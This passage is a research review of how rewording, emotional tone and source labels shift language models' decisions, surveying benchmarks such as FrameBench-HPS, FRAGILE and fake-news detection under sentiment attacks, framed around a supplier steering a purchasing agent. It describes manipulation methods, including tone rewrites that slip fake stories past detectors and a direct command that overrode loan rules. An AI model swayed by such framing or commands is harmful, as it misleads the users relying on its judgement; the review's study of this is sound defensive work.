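The paper's main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. Before seeing the record, the investor considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. In the example, the same rate in fact applies to all five companies, which gives a forecast of (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%. But the entrepreneur suggests that everything changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the forecast to (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80%.

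The investor chooses between the two accounts by asking which makes the record more probable. With θ as the success rate, the calculations are

same rate throughout: ∫ θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

fresh start after two: ∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 8.3%.

The false account fits five times better because the entrepreneur designed it after seeing the results. The investor errs by judging the accounts on fit alone. If the investor had initially considered a fresh start at that point a tenth as likely as a constant rate, the better fit would raise that to half as likely, and the combined forecast would be about 65%.

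Persuaders of this kind are limited because the better an account fits what the reader already believes, the less surprising it makes the data and the less it changes those beliefs. Nobody can persuade a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. For the same reason, competition between persuaders doesn't reliably bring out the truth. It favours accounts that make the data unsurprising, so readers learn too little from the data.

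Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that readers can't invent their own accounts, don't discount accounts from biased experts, and don't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose a story after seeing the data. They report that their main results hold when readers are somewhat more sceptical. A language model can readily produce alternative accounts when asked, so the first assumption may fit it less well than it fits a household investor. This doesn't show that a purchasing agent would do so unprompted.

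### Telling updating from error

These arguments suggest three categories for a changed decision.

| Category | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate updating | The presentation is evidence, given who chose it and how, and the decision moves no further than that evidence supports | A neutral engineer writes "two failed", and the agent becomes slightly more cautious |
| Harmless variation | The presentation is not evidence, the user would accept either decision, and repeated choices don't add up to a loss | The agent switches between two equally suitable suppliers |
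| Exploitable error | The decision moves further than the evidence supports, the user is worse off, and someone with a stake can cause it | The agent is 97% sure after reading five reports that the supplier picked, and places an order it would have declined at 81% |

Overreactions in unpredictable directions are errors too, but a supplier can't reliably exploit them.

An experiment that assigns the wording at random and counts how often the model's answer flips can't separate these categories, because the model may assume that an ordinary speaker chose the words. The experimenter should vary what they tell the model about how the wording was chosen. A model that updates sensibly would respond to wording chosen by a neutral colleague but largely ignore wording that a program picked at random. It would also ignore positive wording that any seller would use. Giving the model both figures and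 the usual pass rate removes another explanation, since it no longer has to guess what is typical. When testing the effect of selected documents, the experimenter should tell the model how many documents exist and how someone chose among them. The experimenter can then compare the model's confidence with a calculated answer, such as the 81% above.

Showing that a frame left the user worse off requires a task with a known best choice. In *Attention, Information, and Persuasion*, Conlon (2024) had people decide repeatedly whether to buy artificial goods with several attributes. Telling them the value of one desirable attribute increased demand. Information leakage can't easily explain this, because the attribute was chosen at random and demand rose even when people already knew its value. Since the experiment fixed what each attribute was worth, Conlon could also compare people's choices with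 the best ones.

To show that a supplier could exploit the error, the experimenter can let a supplier with realistic access choose the wording or documents, then count how many more bad orders the model places than with a neutral presentation.

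## Does rewording the same facts change a model's decision?

The strict invariance test by Zhang and colleagues comes from FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark they published in October 2026. It contains 240 invented situations in which someone asks about health, money, education and work, or a legal matter. In one, a person is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gives a 60% chance of a good financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance of not getting one. In both, the person then asks, "What should I do?" Each situation appears with four different chances of success, from 20% to 80%.

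Overall, 32.4% of answers changed, nearly always to or from "uncertain", but the seven models differed widely.

| Model | Answer changed | Changed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

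GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average considerably. The other six average about 27%.

At least 92% of the 2,153 changed answers were less favourable when the prompt mentioned failure. Of these, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Someone who wanted to discourage an investment could therefore use loss wording. Three human raters, who didn't know which wording each model had seen, also judged that the answers to loss prompts made the action sound slightly riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale).

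Random variation explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues repeated conversational versions of 32 situations on three of the models. Answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time. Neutral paraphrases would be a stronger baseline, because repeating a prompt shows only how much a model's answers vary on identical text. Some of the 27-point difference could come from sensitivity to any change in wording.

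The benchmark also has no correct answers. The startup prompt doesn't say how much the investor could gain or lose, so "yes", "no" and "uncertain" are all defensible. The results show that the advice changed, but not which version was wrong.

### Retelling a story in a different light

The freer rewrites by Hwang and colleagues belong to FRAGILE, a benchmark from May 2026. It contains 24,070 dilemmas with two options each, drawn from moral problems, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. The rewrites use three kinds of framing:

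- Value-laden narration retells the whole scenario in the light of a value such as security or tradition.
- Time framing describes the consequences of one option as immediate and those of the other as distant.
- Vividness turns a plain description into an action scene. A clerk who "hands you an alert" now "snaps an alert into your hands".

Every rewrite favours the option that the model first rejected. If a model chose to treat patient A, for example, the time-framed version uses urgent language to describe treating patient B. An interested party would do much the same. This design also weakens a claim in *FRAGILE*, the study's conference abstract, that the flips consistently follow the framing's intended direction. With only two options, a flip could hardly go any other way.

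The table shows how often three small models changed their decisions, with the rate for neutral paraphrase in brackets.

| Model | Value-laden narration | Time framing | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9% (18.0%) | 30.2% (23.3%) | 17.4% (18.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 36.3% (21.4%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 8.6% (11.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% (21.5%) | 37.9% (19.8%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-laden narration adds 15 to 26 percentage points to the baseline flip rate and time framing adds 7 to 18, while vividness adds nothing. The study's headline figure, an average flip rate of 28.6%, is much less informative because it matches the overall figure for Llama alone (Mistral's is 21.9% and Qwen's 32.3%) and includes flips that any paraphrase would cause. A simple average of Llama's three results is 29% with framing and 20% with neutral paraphrase, so paraphrasing alone could explain about two-thirds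 of its flips.

Even the effect of value-laden narration may be partly a response to new information. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. The security version calls the sacrifice "the one action that will prevent it", although the original doesn't rule out other ways, and omits the cost to the child's family, which the original mentions. Hwang and colleagues present this rewrite as an example that earned full marks in their quality checks.

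The three main models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and they had to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word) without reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same ranking of the three framings, though GPT-4o-mini was much steadier. Size alone doesn't seem to make a model steadier. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative of the Llama model in the table, flipped 86.1% of its decisions before the researchers applied VALIGN, their method for steadying a model's internal representations. That rate is so high that attributing it to framing would require a paraphrase baseline for this model.

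### Where the change appears inside the model

Hwang and colleagues also looked for where in the model's computation framing takes effect. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the answer the model favors at that stage.

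Let c be the option that the model originally chose, r the one it rejected, and s the score of each at a given layer. The effect of framing on the lead of c over r is

Δ = [s(c) − s(r)] with framing − [s(c) − s(r)] without framing.

Hwang and colleagues compared Δ between cases where the decision flipped and cases where it didn't. The difference stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and grew sharply in the last few. Value-laden narration partly departed from this pattern, with modest differences from the middle layers onwards. The lens also showed that time framing made words such as "immediate" and "instantly" more prominent, while value-laden narration had no clear effect on which words stood out.

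The researchers conclude that framing changes the decision late, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They sorted the cases by the final answer, so the two groups had to differ by the last layer whatever caused the flips. The logit lens also detects only information already in a form close to output words, so it could miss an effect of the framing that earlier layers hold in another form. A more direct test would copy the hidden state at one layer from the framed run into the unframed run and check whether the decision flips.

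### When the model can read more first

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026) tests whether wording affects models less when they can read more information. The models chose between saving a third of something for certain and a gamble that would save all or none of it. The four scenarios involved 600 people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 pieces of equipment in a storm and 600 hectares threatened by wildfire. Each appeared in both gain and loss wording. Seven cards gave further information on matters such as cost, reliability and the worst case, and a model could open them, up to a set limit, before choosing.

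The table gives the framing gap: the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

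Without cards, the wording shifted all six models' choices in the same direction as it shifts people's. Five of the gaps were well above the gap of about 25 points seen in people in replications of the disease problem. With cards, the gap nearly closed in some models and stayed wide in others. In GPT-4o-mini, it was larger than without cards.

The gaps could have shrunk even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, such as extra side effects or a later start. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time, so these details could mostly change choices under loss wording, which would narrow the gap. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which may have cancelled out the original frame. The prompt format changed too, because the models answered in two steps instead of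 one when cards were available. The format was the same at limits of 2 and 4 cards, and between those limits the gap shrank in four models and grew in two.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario, in which "400 people will die for certain". Without that scenario, their gaps with cards were between 0 and 3 points. The models may have been repeating a familiar pattern, since the outbreak closely resembles the disease problem, or reacting to the explicit mention of deaths. Paraphrasing the scenarios also changed the gap without cards, by 7 to 50 points depending on the model. A framing effect measured on one story in one wording therefore does not reliably predict how a model will treat a supplier's page.

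The study also gave the four scenarios to 198 students. Their choices showed a 19-point gap when they had opened at most one card and no clear gap when they had opened more. But the students decided how many cards to open, and each saw the gain scenarios first, so the cards may not explain the difference.

### Same rules, different emphasis

Wang and Zhang (2026) ran the largest survey of models in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They described a vote to 82 models from 11 families and asked each to choose option A or B, 20 times per wording. In the vote, people who choose A always survive, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too.

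In one wording, which stresses the individual, you will survive if you choose A, and you will die if you choose B and fewer than half of people choose B. In the other, which stresses the group, those who chose B will die if most people choose A, and everyone will survive if most choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the individual wording and 68.8% of answers to the group wording. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek's went only from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

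The two wordings give the same rules, except that only the individual wording covers an exact tie. But the group wording leaves the reader to work out that A is always safe, so this is closer to emphasis framing than to a pair of equivalent sentences. The wording could also be evidence about which choice is safer. If every voter reads the same text and the group wording makes people more likely to choose B, then B is safer under that wording. Wang and Zhang's experiment can't distinguish a model that reasons this way from one that just echoes the prompt's tone. They also used a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical, so their evidence amounts to 82 related models rather than thousands of independent decisions.

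The person asking the question can also supply the emphasis. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on questions that name a possible answer. In one case, a user wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The model must classify the legal issue, and the benchmark counts "courts" as right and "consumer" as wrong. Some versions ask only, "Is this a consumer question?" Others first mention a detail from the user's story that points towards the wrong answer, such as dissatisfaction with a store that closed. Negated versions ("This is not a consumer question, correct?") prevent a model from scoring well by always agreeing.

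Each question has a right answer, so a wrong reply is an error and not just a change. Kim and colleagues report that models with high average accuracy can still fail at least one version of almost every case. That measure is very demanding because each yes-or-no case has at least 54 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, with mistakes at random, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. A better measure of framing is the difference in accuracy between questions that name the right answer and questions that name a wrong one. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, a dispute with a chain store could reasonably count as a consumer matter.

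### Are reasoning models steadier?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several results suggest that this reduces framing effects. In the voting study, models answering without visible reasoning chose B 5.4% of the time under the individual wording and 81.1% under the group wording. With reasoning, the figures were 0.3% and 25.4%, so the gap was 25 points instead of 76. Wang and Zhang didn't assign reasoning at random, and the models that reasoned may differ in other ways.

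The main evidence that a model's decisions can stay steady when facts are reworded comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which gave 20 models choices between gambles with exact payoffs. The models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely matched a rule of always picking the option with the higher average payoff, with correlations of 0.86 or more, where 1 is a perfect match. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5. Their choices also depended heavily on the order of the options, whether outcomes were framed as gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation.

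Ge and colleagues traced the difference to training in mathematical reasoning. The ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like the conversational models, while the math-trained version of the same size behaved like the reasoning models.

But the loss frame in Ge and colleagues' study changes the facts as well as the wording. One problem offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a sure 3,500. The loss version offers an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. The gamble wins 4,000 on average in the first problem and loses 4,000 on average in the second, so a model that chooses by average payoff should take the gamble in the first and the sure loss in the second. Ge and colleagues therefore count a model as consistent if its preference reverses. Their result shows that reasoning models calculate reliably when gains become losses. It doesn't directly show that these models ignore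 a change of wording, although a model that converts text into average payoffs before choosing should get the same numbers from "200 saved" and "400 die".

This helps to explain why GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed a third of its answers in FrameBench-HPS. The task is a more likely cause than the slight difference in version between the two studies, which tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The version can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies and was among the steady reasoning models in the gambles, yet it changed 32.6% of its answers in FrameBench-HPS.

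The startup question gives a probability but doesn't say how much the investor stands to gain or lose, so it can't be solved by arithmetic the way a gamble with exact payoffs can. The model has to fill in the missing information, and the wording may influence how it does so. FrameBench-HPS also allows "uncertain" as an answer, so a slight change in the model's leaning can count as a changed recommendation, when it might have had no visible effect with only two options.

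The wording may also reveal something about the user, since someone who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be more worried than someone who mentions the 60% chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the changes disappeared when the prompt stated both probabilities. But stating both also removes any hint about the user's mood, so the result doesn't show whether the models were responding to the framing itself or to that hint.

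Two additions to the startup prompt would help explain why GPT-5's answers changed with the wording. If its answers became consistent once it was told the possible gain and loss, the missing payoffs were probably the cause. If they became consistent once it was told that a computer had picked the wording at random, it had probably been treating the wording as a clue about the user. For a purchasing agent, missing payoffs are the more worrying possibility, because a supplier's page may list how many batches passed but not what a failed valve would cost the buyer. Even an agent that is good at arithmetic may then lack the figures it needs to weigh the risk.

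### Stable choices, unstable probabilities

All these experiments count which option the model chose, so they can miss large changes in how close the decision was. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* Jev is a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Other software can act on these numbers directly.

On a version of the classic gain-loss problem, Jev chose the safe option in 100% of answers under gain wording and 97% under loss wording. By that measure it was far steadier than the students in the original study. But loss wording raised the probability that Jev assigned to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. Its confidence score fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%. With two options, this score is

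confidence = 2p − 1,

where p is the probability of the chosen option. So p fell from about 95% to around 60%, while the choice hardly ever changed.

FRAGILE similarly reports that value-laden narration shifted Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities substantially in 17.9% of cases without changing its decision. A flip rate does not measure these shifts because it includes only changed decisions.

In a rewritten version of the problem, Jev chose the safe option all 1,000 times, and loss wording *lowered* the probability of the gamble by about 11 points. A framing effect on a famous problem may therefore not run in the same direction on unfamiliar text. The contrast was sharper on another classic puzzle, which tests whether people wrongly judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and an adapted version incorrectly all 500 times.

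Whether a hidden shift matters depends on what the surrounding software does with the probability. If a purchasing system follows the model's choice, a fall from 95% to 60% changes nothing. But if the system orders automatically only when the probability is above 80%, the same fall sends the decision to a human buyer.

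## Do emotional tone and source labels change a model's judgement?

The valve supplier can make its page sound more enthusiastic, or credit the test results to someone else, without changing any of the results. A model can encounter emotional tone in the material it judges, such as the supplier's page, or in the user's request. An outsider normally controls only the material, so even if a model reacts to an anxious user, a supplier may not be able to steer it through tone.

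### Fake news in a calmer tone

Fake-news detection is a useful test because every article is already labelled real or fake, so a changed verdict is either a correction or a mistake. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) told a language model to rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing any facts. The articles came from two collections, PolitiFact (political news) and GossipCop (celebrity news), and half of each was fake.

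In the first test, the researchers gave the real articles a negative tone and the fake ones a positive tone. The table shows each detector's F1 score on PolitiFact. F1 combines the share of fake articles a detector catches with the share of the articles it flags that are actually fake. The scores here average that measure with the same one for real articles. Random guessing would score about 50.

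| Detector | Original articles | Rewritten articles |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a small model trained for this task | 81.3 | 59.8 |
| SheepDog, trained to ignore writing style | 89.9 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with no special training | 72.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with no special training | 58.4 | 53.3 |

The two general-purpose models lost least, but Qwen had little accuracy to lose.

The researchers had expected a positive tone to make articles look real. To check, they gave Llama all three versions of each article and counted the changed verdicts. Adding up those counts gives the share of all articles that Llama called fake:

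| Version | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 27% |
| Positive | 42% | 53% |
| Negative | 48% | 59% |
| Neutral | 23% | 23% |

Llama was more likely to judge a story fake if its tone was emotional, whether positive or negative, than if it was neutral. Of the 267 fake GossipCop stories it had correctly identified, it missed 128 after a neutral rewrite, compared with 26 after a positive one and 34 after a negative one. A neutral tone could therefore help someone spread false gossip, and a negative tone could help someone get a true story dismissed. Of the 633 real stories Llama had accepted, it rejected 47% after a negative rewrite and 13% after a neutral one. The 13% is a rough estimate of the effect of rewriting by itself.

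A neutral tone doesn't make every detector more likely to classify a story as real. SheepDog classified 93% of the real GossipCop stories as fake after a neutral rewrite. It may have been reacting to traces of machine writing instead of tone, and the experiment can't separate the two because it has no rewrite that keeps the original tone.

The rewrites sometimes changed facts as well as tone. An expert compared 30 rewrites with their originals, ten for each tone. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the negative ones did. The other three failed mostly because of altered quotations. Ten is a small sample, so the true error rate for neutral versions could plausibly be as high as 25%.

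It may be reasonable for these detectors to use tone, because they were given only the article and no evidence to check it against. If people who invent news usually write more emotionally, then emotional tone is a clue that an article is fake, but it stops being one when forgers know that detectors use it.

Tahmasebi and colleagues' system, AdSent, removes emotional tone as a clue by rewriting every article in a neutral tone, both when training the detector and before each verdict. It scored 87.8 on neutral PolitiFact articles, against 83.0 for SheepDog and 59.3 for Llama without training for the task. AdSent also matched SheepDog on the original articles, where both scored 89.9. However, the researchers didn't compare AdSent, which is a version of Llama trained for the task, with the same model trained on the original articles. Some of its advantage may come from training a larger model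 than SheepDog's rather than from the neutral text.

### Alarming headlines

Many systems score or rank news rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict as a detector does. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, asked four Chinese models to rate, on five-point scales, how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. They wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half real and half invented.

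Compared with a plain headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the severity rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model. A positive headline lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points. The emotional version also removed information by replacing an exact number with an approximate one, so its effect can't be attributed to tone alone. The study gives no confidence intervals for these differences. In 29 pairs of published news headlines, the manipulative one raised the rating by only 0.19 to 0.54 points, so the headlines written for the study probably overstate the usual effect.

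Zhou and Zhang also measured how common such headlines are by classifying 63,926 Chinese headlines from January to September 2026. They found suspense, threats or several manipulative devices at once in 6.8% of headlines from Xinhua, the state news agency, and 17.2% of those from the regional site Jingchu Net. Across the outlets, 25.2% of health headlines used them.

All four models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the plain ones, so a model can rate a headline as more misleading and still give the event a higher severity score. The models gave the two ratings in separate tasks. Instructing a model to allow for misleading wording before it judges severity might reduce the effect, but Zhou and Zhang did not test this.

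When the models could read the article as well as the headline, the effect on severity fell by 54% for MiMo, 64% for LongCat, 75% for DeepSeek and 80% for Dots. If those reductions apply to the emotional headlines, between 0.16 and 0.35 points of the original shift remained. A model that sees only a headline has to guess much of what happened, and a strong word is a reasonable basis for a guess. The article supplies the missing facts. Including it is an easy defence against a sensational headline on a sober article, but it offers less protection when the same interested party wrote both.

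### A complaint with a silver lining

Models also resemble people in how they read mixed emotional signals, though only loosely. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) introduced WildFrame, a dataset built from 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements in Amazon reviews. GPT-4 extended each statement with a clause of the opposite sentiment, so "I won the highest prize" might gain "although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and eleven models then judged whether the whole statement was positive or negative.

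Adding a silver lining to a complaint changed the overall judgement more often than adding a complaint to praise, for people and for every model except GPT-4o. Across the statements, GPT-3.5's judgements had the lowest correlation with people's, at 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-4o had the second lowest, at 0.57. GPT-5-mini reached 0.61, which still leaves more than 60% of the variation in its judgements unexplained by people's.

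When people and GPT-5-mini disagreed, the model tended to give more weight to the negative part of the text. When a reviewer loved a product but found it too expensive, people tended to see a positive review with a small reservation, while the model gave more weight to the complaint. When a statement described childhood trauma and then mentioned resilience, people more often accepted the hopeful ending, while the model focused on the trauma.

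WildFrame doesn't show that tone alone changes models' judgements, because the longer statement adds a new fact, the loss of one's friends, that should change a reader's judgement too. It also doesn't measure decisions. A model that labels a review "negative" may be no less likely to buy the product, and WildFrame doesn't show how sales praise affects a model's choice between products.

### Tone in the user's question

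In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) put 52 questions to GPT-4 in three emotional tones and had the model classify its own answers as positive, neutral or negative.

| Tone of the question | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| Neutral | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| Negative | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

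Negative questions drew more positive answers than neutral ones did. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and suggests that the model tries to comfort frustrated users.

The questions suggest a simpler explanation. The neutral version of one was "Does coffee improve concentration?" The positive version called the benefit obvious, and the negative version called the claim dubious and asked GPT-4 to agree. Both express an opinion about coffee as well as a mood. GPT-4 was also told to rate an answer as positive if it affirmed the claim, so telling a sceptical user that coffee does help would count as a rebound. That answer may correct the user accurately without being comforting.

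The numbers are also questionable, because GPT-4 answered each version only once and the table implies 13 negative answers where the paper's overall count gives 21. Bardol reports that tone hardly mattered on sensitive subjects such as justice and drugs, but in his figures for those subjects, 67% of the answers to negative questions were negative, compared with none of the answers to positive questions. The study is weak evidence about tone, and more plausibly shows that GPT-4's answers depend on the opinion a user expresses.

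A model can have good reasons to respond to a user's mood, for instance by explaining a bad test result more gently, but it would be a mistake to change the result itself. Measuring whether mood changes a model's answers requires questions with known answers, and the user's mood must be expressed without indicating which answer they expect.

### The same statement from someone else

Source labels are easier to isolate than tone because the judged text can stay the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral each write 50 statements per subject on 24 subjects, including vaccination, climate policy and Taiwan. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others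 attributed the statement to a person, a person from China, France or the United States, a language model in general, or one of the four models. *Science Advances* published a version of the study in November 2025.

When the author was hidden, average agreement was generally above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. Taiwan was the main exception. DeepSeek's agreement with Grok's statements about Taiwan's sovereignty averaged only 56%.

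Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points across all subjects. On international relations, its agreement fell by 24.4 points, Grok's by 14.2 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5, which could be due to chance. The label had no visible effect on environmental subjects, and on the war in Gaza it slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement. Agreement started so high that labels could lower it by much more than they could raise it.

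The researchers also picked out individual statements to show how large a change could be:

| Statement | Model | Credited to "a person" | Credited to a person from a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan is a sovereign state | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Support for Ukraine against Russia | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| The media should be independent | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
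| Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (United States) |

DeepSeek's explanation for its zero on the Taiwan statement was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok's explanation similarly faulted the healthcare proposal for not matching the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models judged each statement from the viewpoint they expected its author to hold. On this account, the label changed the question the model answered to whether the opinion was typical of someone from that country, without making the author seem less trustworthy.

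Labels naming an AI author had much smaller effects. Mistral's agreement fell by 0.85 points when it was told that a language model had written the statement, and o3-mini's rose by 0.6.

### When the source is evidence

A change of source can be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose that 80% of valve batches pass their test, and that anyone who tests a good batch reports a pass. The supplier's own staff would also report half of the failed batches as passes, while an outside laboratory would do so for only 2%. After a report of a pass, the chance that the batch really passed is

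supplier's staff: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 89%

outside laboratory: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 99.5%.

An agent that ignored the label would lose useful evidence, because it can't inspect the valves and has to rely on whoever did.

The source matters less when the whole argument is on the page, because a reader can assess an argument for media independence without knowing who wrote it. The author's nationality might still be evidence of sincerity or knowledge, but in the Taiwan example it should, if anything, have counted in the argument's favor, since someone who departs from their own government's position is less likely to be just repeating it. A drop from 85% to zero is therefore hard to defend as updating on evidence.

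The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, suggests asking a model the same question with and without the source. This shows whether the label changed the answer, but not which answer is better. In the valve example, the answer given with the label is better. A fuller test would check whether the model responds to relevant labels, such as who ran the tests, and ignores irrelevant ones, such as the laboratory's home city.

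All of Germani and Spitale's human labels were false, because language models had written the statements. A truthful attacker could still choose a spokesperson the model is likely to favour, or mention a rival's nationality even when it is irrelevant to the product. The results for environmental subjects suggest that nationality may matter little outside politics, so the 24-point effect may not occur on a page about valves.

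### A hardship story and a credit score

By contrast, Chun and Elkins (2026) found in *The Paradox of Robustness* that moving personal stories had almost no effect on models' decisions. They gave eight models nine cases about loans, medical triage and students' grade appeals. Each case had explicit rules and a correct decision.

In one, a homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a FICO score (an American measure of creditworthiness) of at least 680. Chun and Elkins compared three versions of the file.

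| Added or changed | FICO score | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid story of insecure housing and personal danger | 672 | Deny |
| A neutral passage on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden | 672 | Deny |
| A higher credit score | 700 | Approve |

The neutral passage is within 10% of the length of the hardship story, so a difference between the first two versions can't come from prompt length. The third version is a positive control to check that the model changes its decision when the evidence changes. Without it, a model that denied every application would look resistant to emotion.

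Across all nine cases, the rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral passage, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. More intense stories had no larger effect than mild ones. Chun and Elkins express the difference as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

They found an h with a magnitude of 0.003, and they cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 for framing effects in people. If the approval rate started at 34%, an h of 0.3 would raise it to about 49%, while an h of 0.003 would raise it to about 34.1%.

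Nobody gave these nine cases to people, so the human figures come from other experiments. The closest comparison is with jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence, where Chun and Elkins cite an h of 0.30 to 0.45. But inadmissible evidence can be strong evidence of guilt, whereas a hardship story has no bearing on whether 672 is at least 680. The claim that models are a hundred times steadier than people therefore needs a direct test.

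In the positive control, where the evidence itself changed, the models made the right decision 82.2% of the time overall. They did so 97% to 100% of the time in four financial and medical cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two of the grade appeals. Resistance to an emotional story means less in those two appeals, because the models often failed to respond to relevant evidence too.

### Why the story fails where the label succeeds

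Chun and Elkins removed several features of the task to see whether the models' steadiness depended on them. When the models weren't told to ignore the story, favourable decisions rose by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance. Unfamiliar cut-offs, such as a FICO score of 723, made no clear difference either, so the models weren't just repeating memorised decisions. In the hardest version, the researchers deleted the rules that made personal stories inadmissible and placed the story among the facts of the case. The shift was then 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. This range includes no effect, but also effects larger than the 3 points that Chun and Elkins had set as the limit for a negligible one.

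The models' decisions did change when the prompt included a direct command to approve regardless of the rules, with the rate of favourable decisions rising from 33.8% to 84.8%.

All the main cases had a clear rule and the fact needed to apply it. Once a model has read "672" and "at least 680", the decision is clear and leaves no room for emotion to affect it. The models that judged severity from headlines had no such rule and lacked most of the facts, and giving them the article reduced the effect. "How far do you agree?" gives a model even less guidance, which may be why an irrelevant nationality could change how a model interpreted the question. Three further cases that Chun and Elkins wrote to be ambiguous weakly support this explanation. In one, a student had to show "substantial progress", and the emotional story raised favourable decisions by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to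 +17.9.

Other differences could also explain the contrast. Chun and Elkins put the emotion in a separate hardship story and did not use emotional language for the decisive fact, a credit score eight points too low. An emotional headline uses such language for the event itself. Chun and Elkins also made their models choose between two decisions, whereas the headline and source-label studies used rating scales, which pick up shifts too small to change a decision.

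An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the mortgage file and the models the same and changing only the rule. One group of prompts would require a score of at least 680, and another would ask whether the applicant seemed a reasonable risk. If the hardship story mattered only in the second group, the clear rule would be protecting the model in the first. The word "impressive" should then have little effect on a purchasing agent told to order only if at least eight of ten batches passed. The rule would work only if the agent could see all ten results.

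## Does sales language change which product or tool an AI picks?

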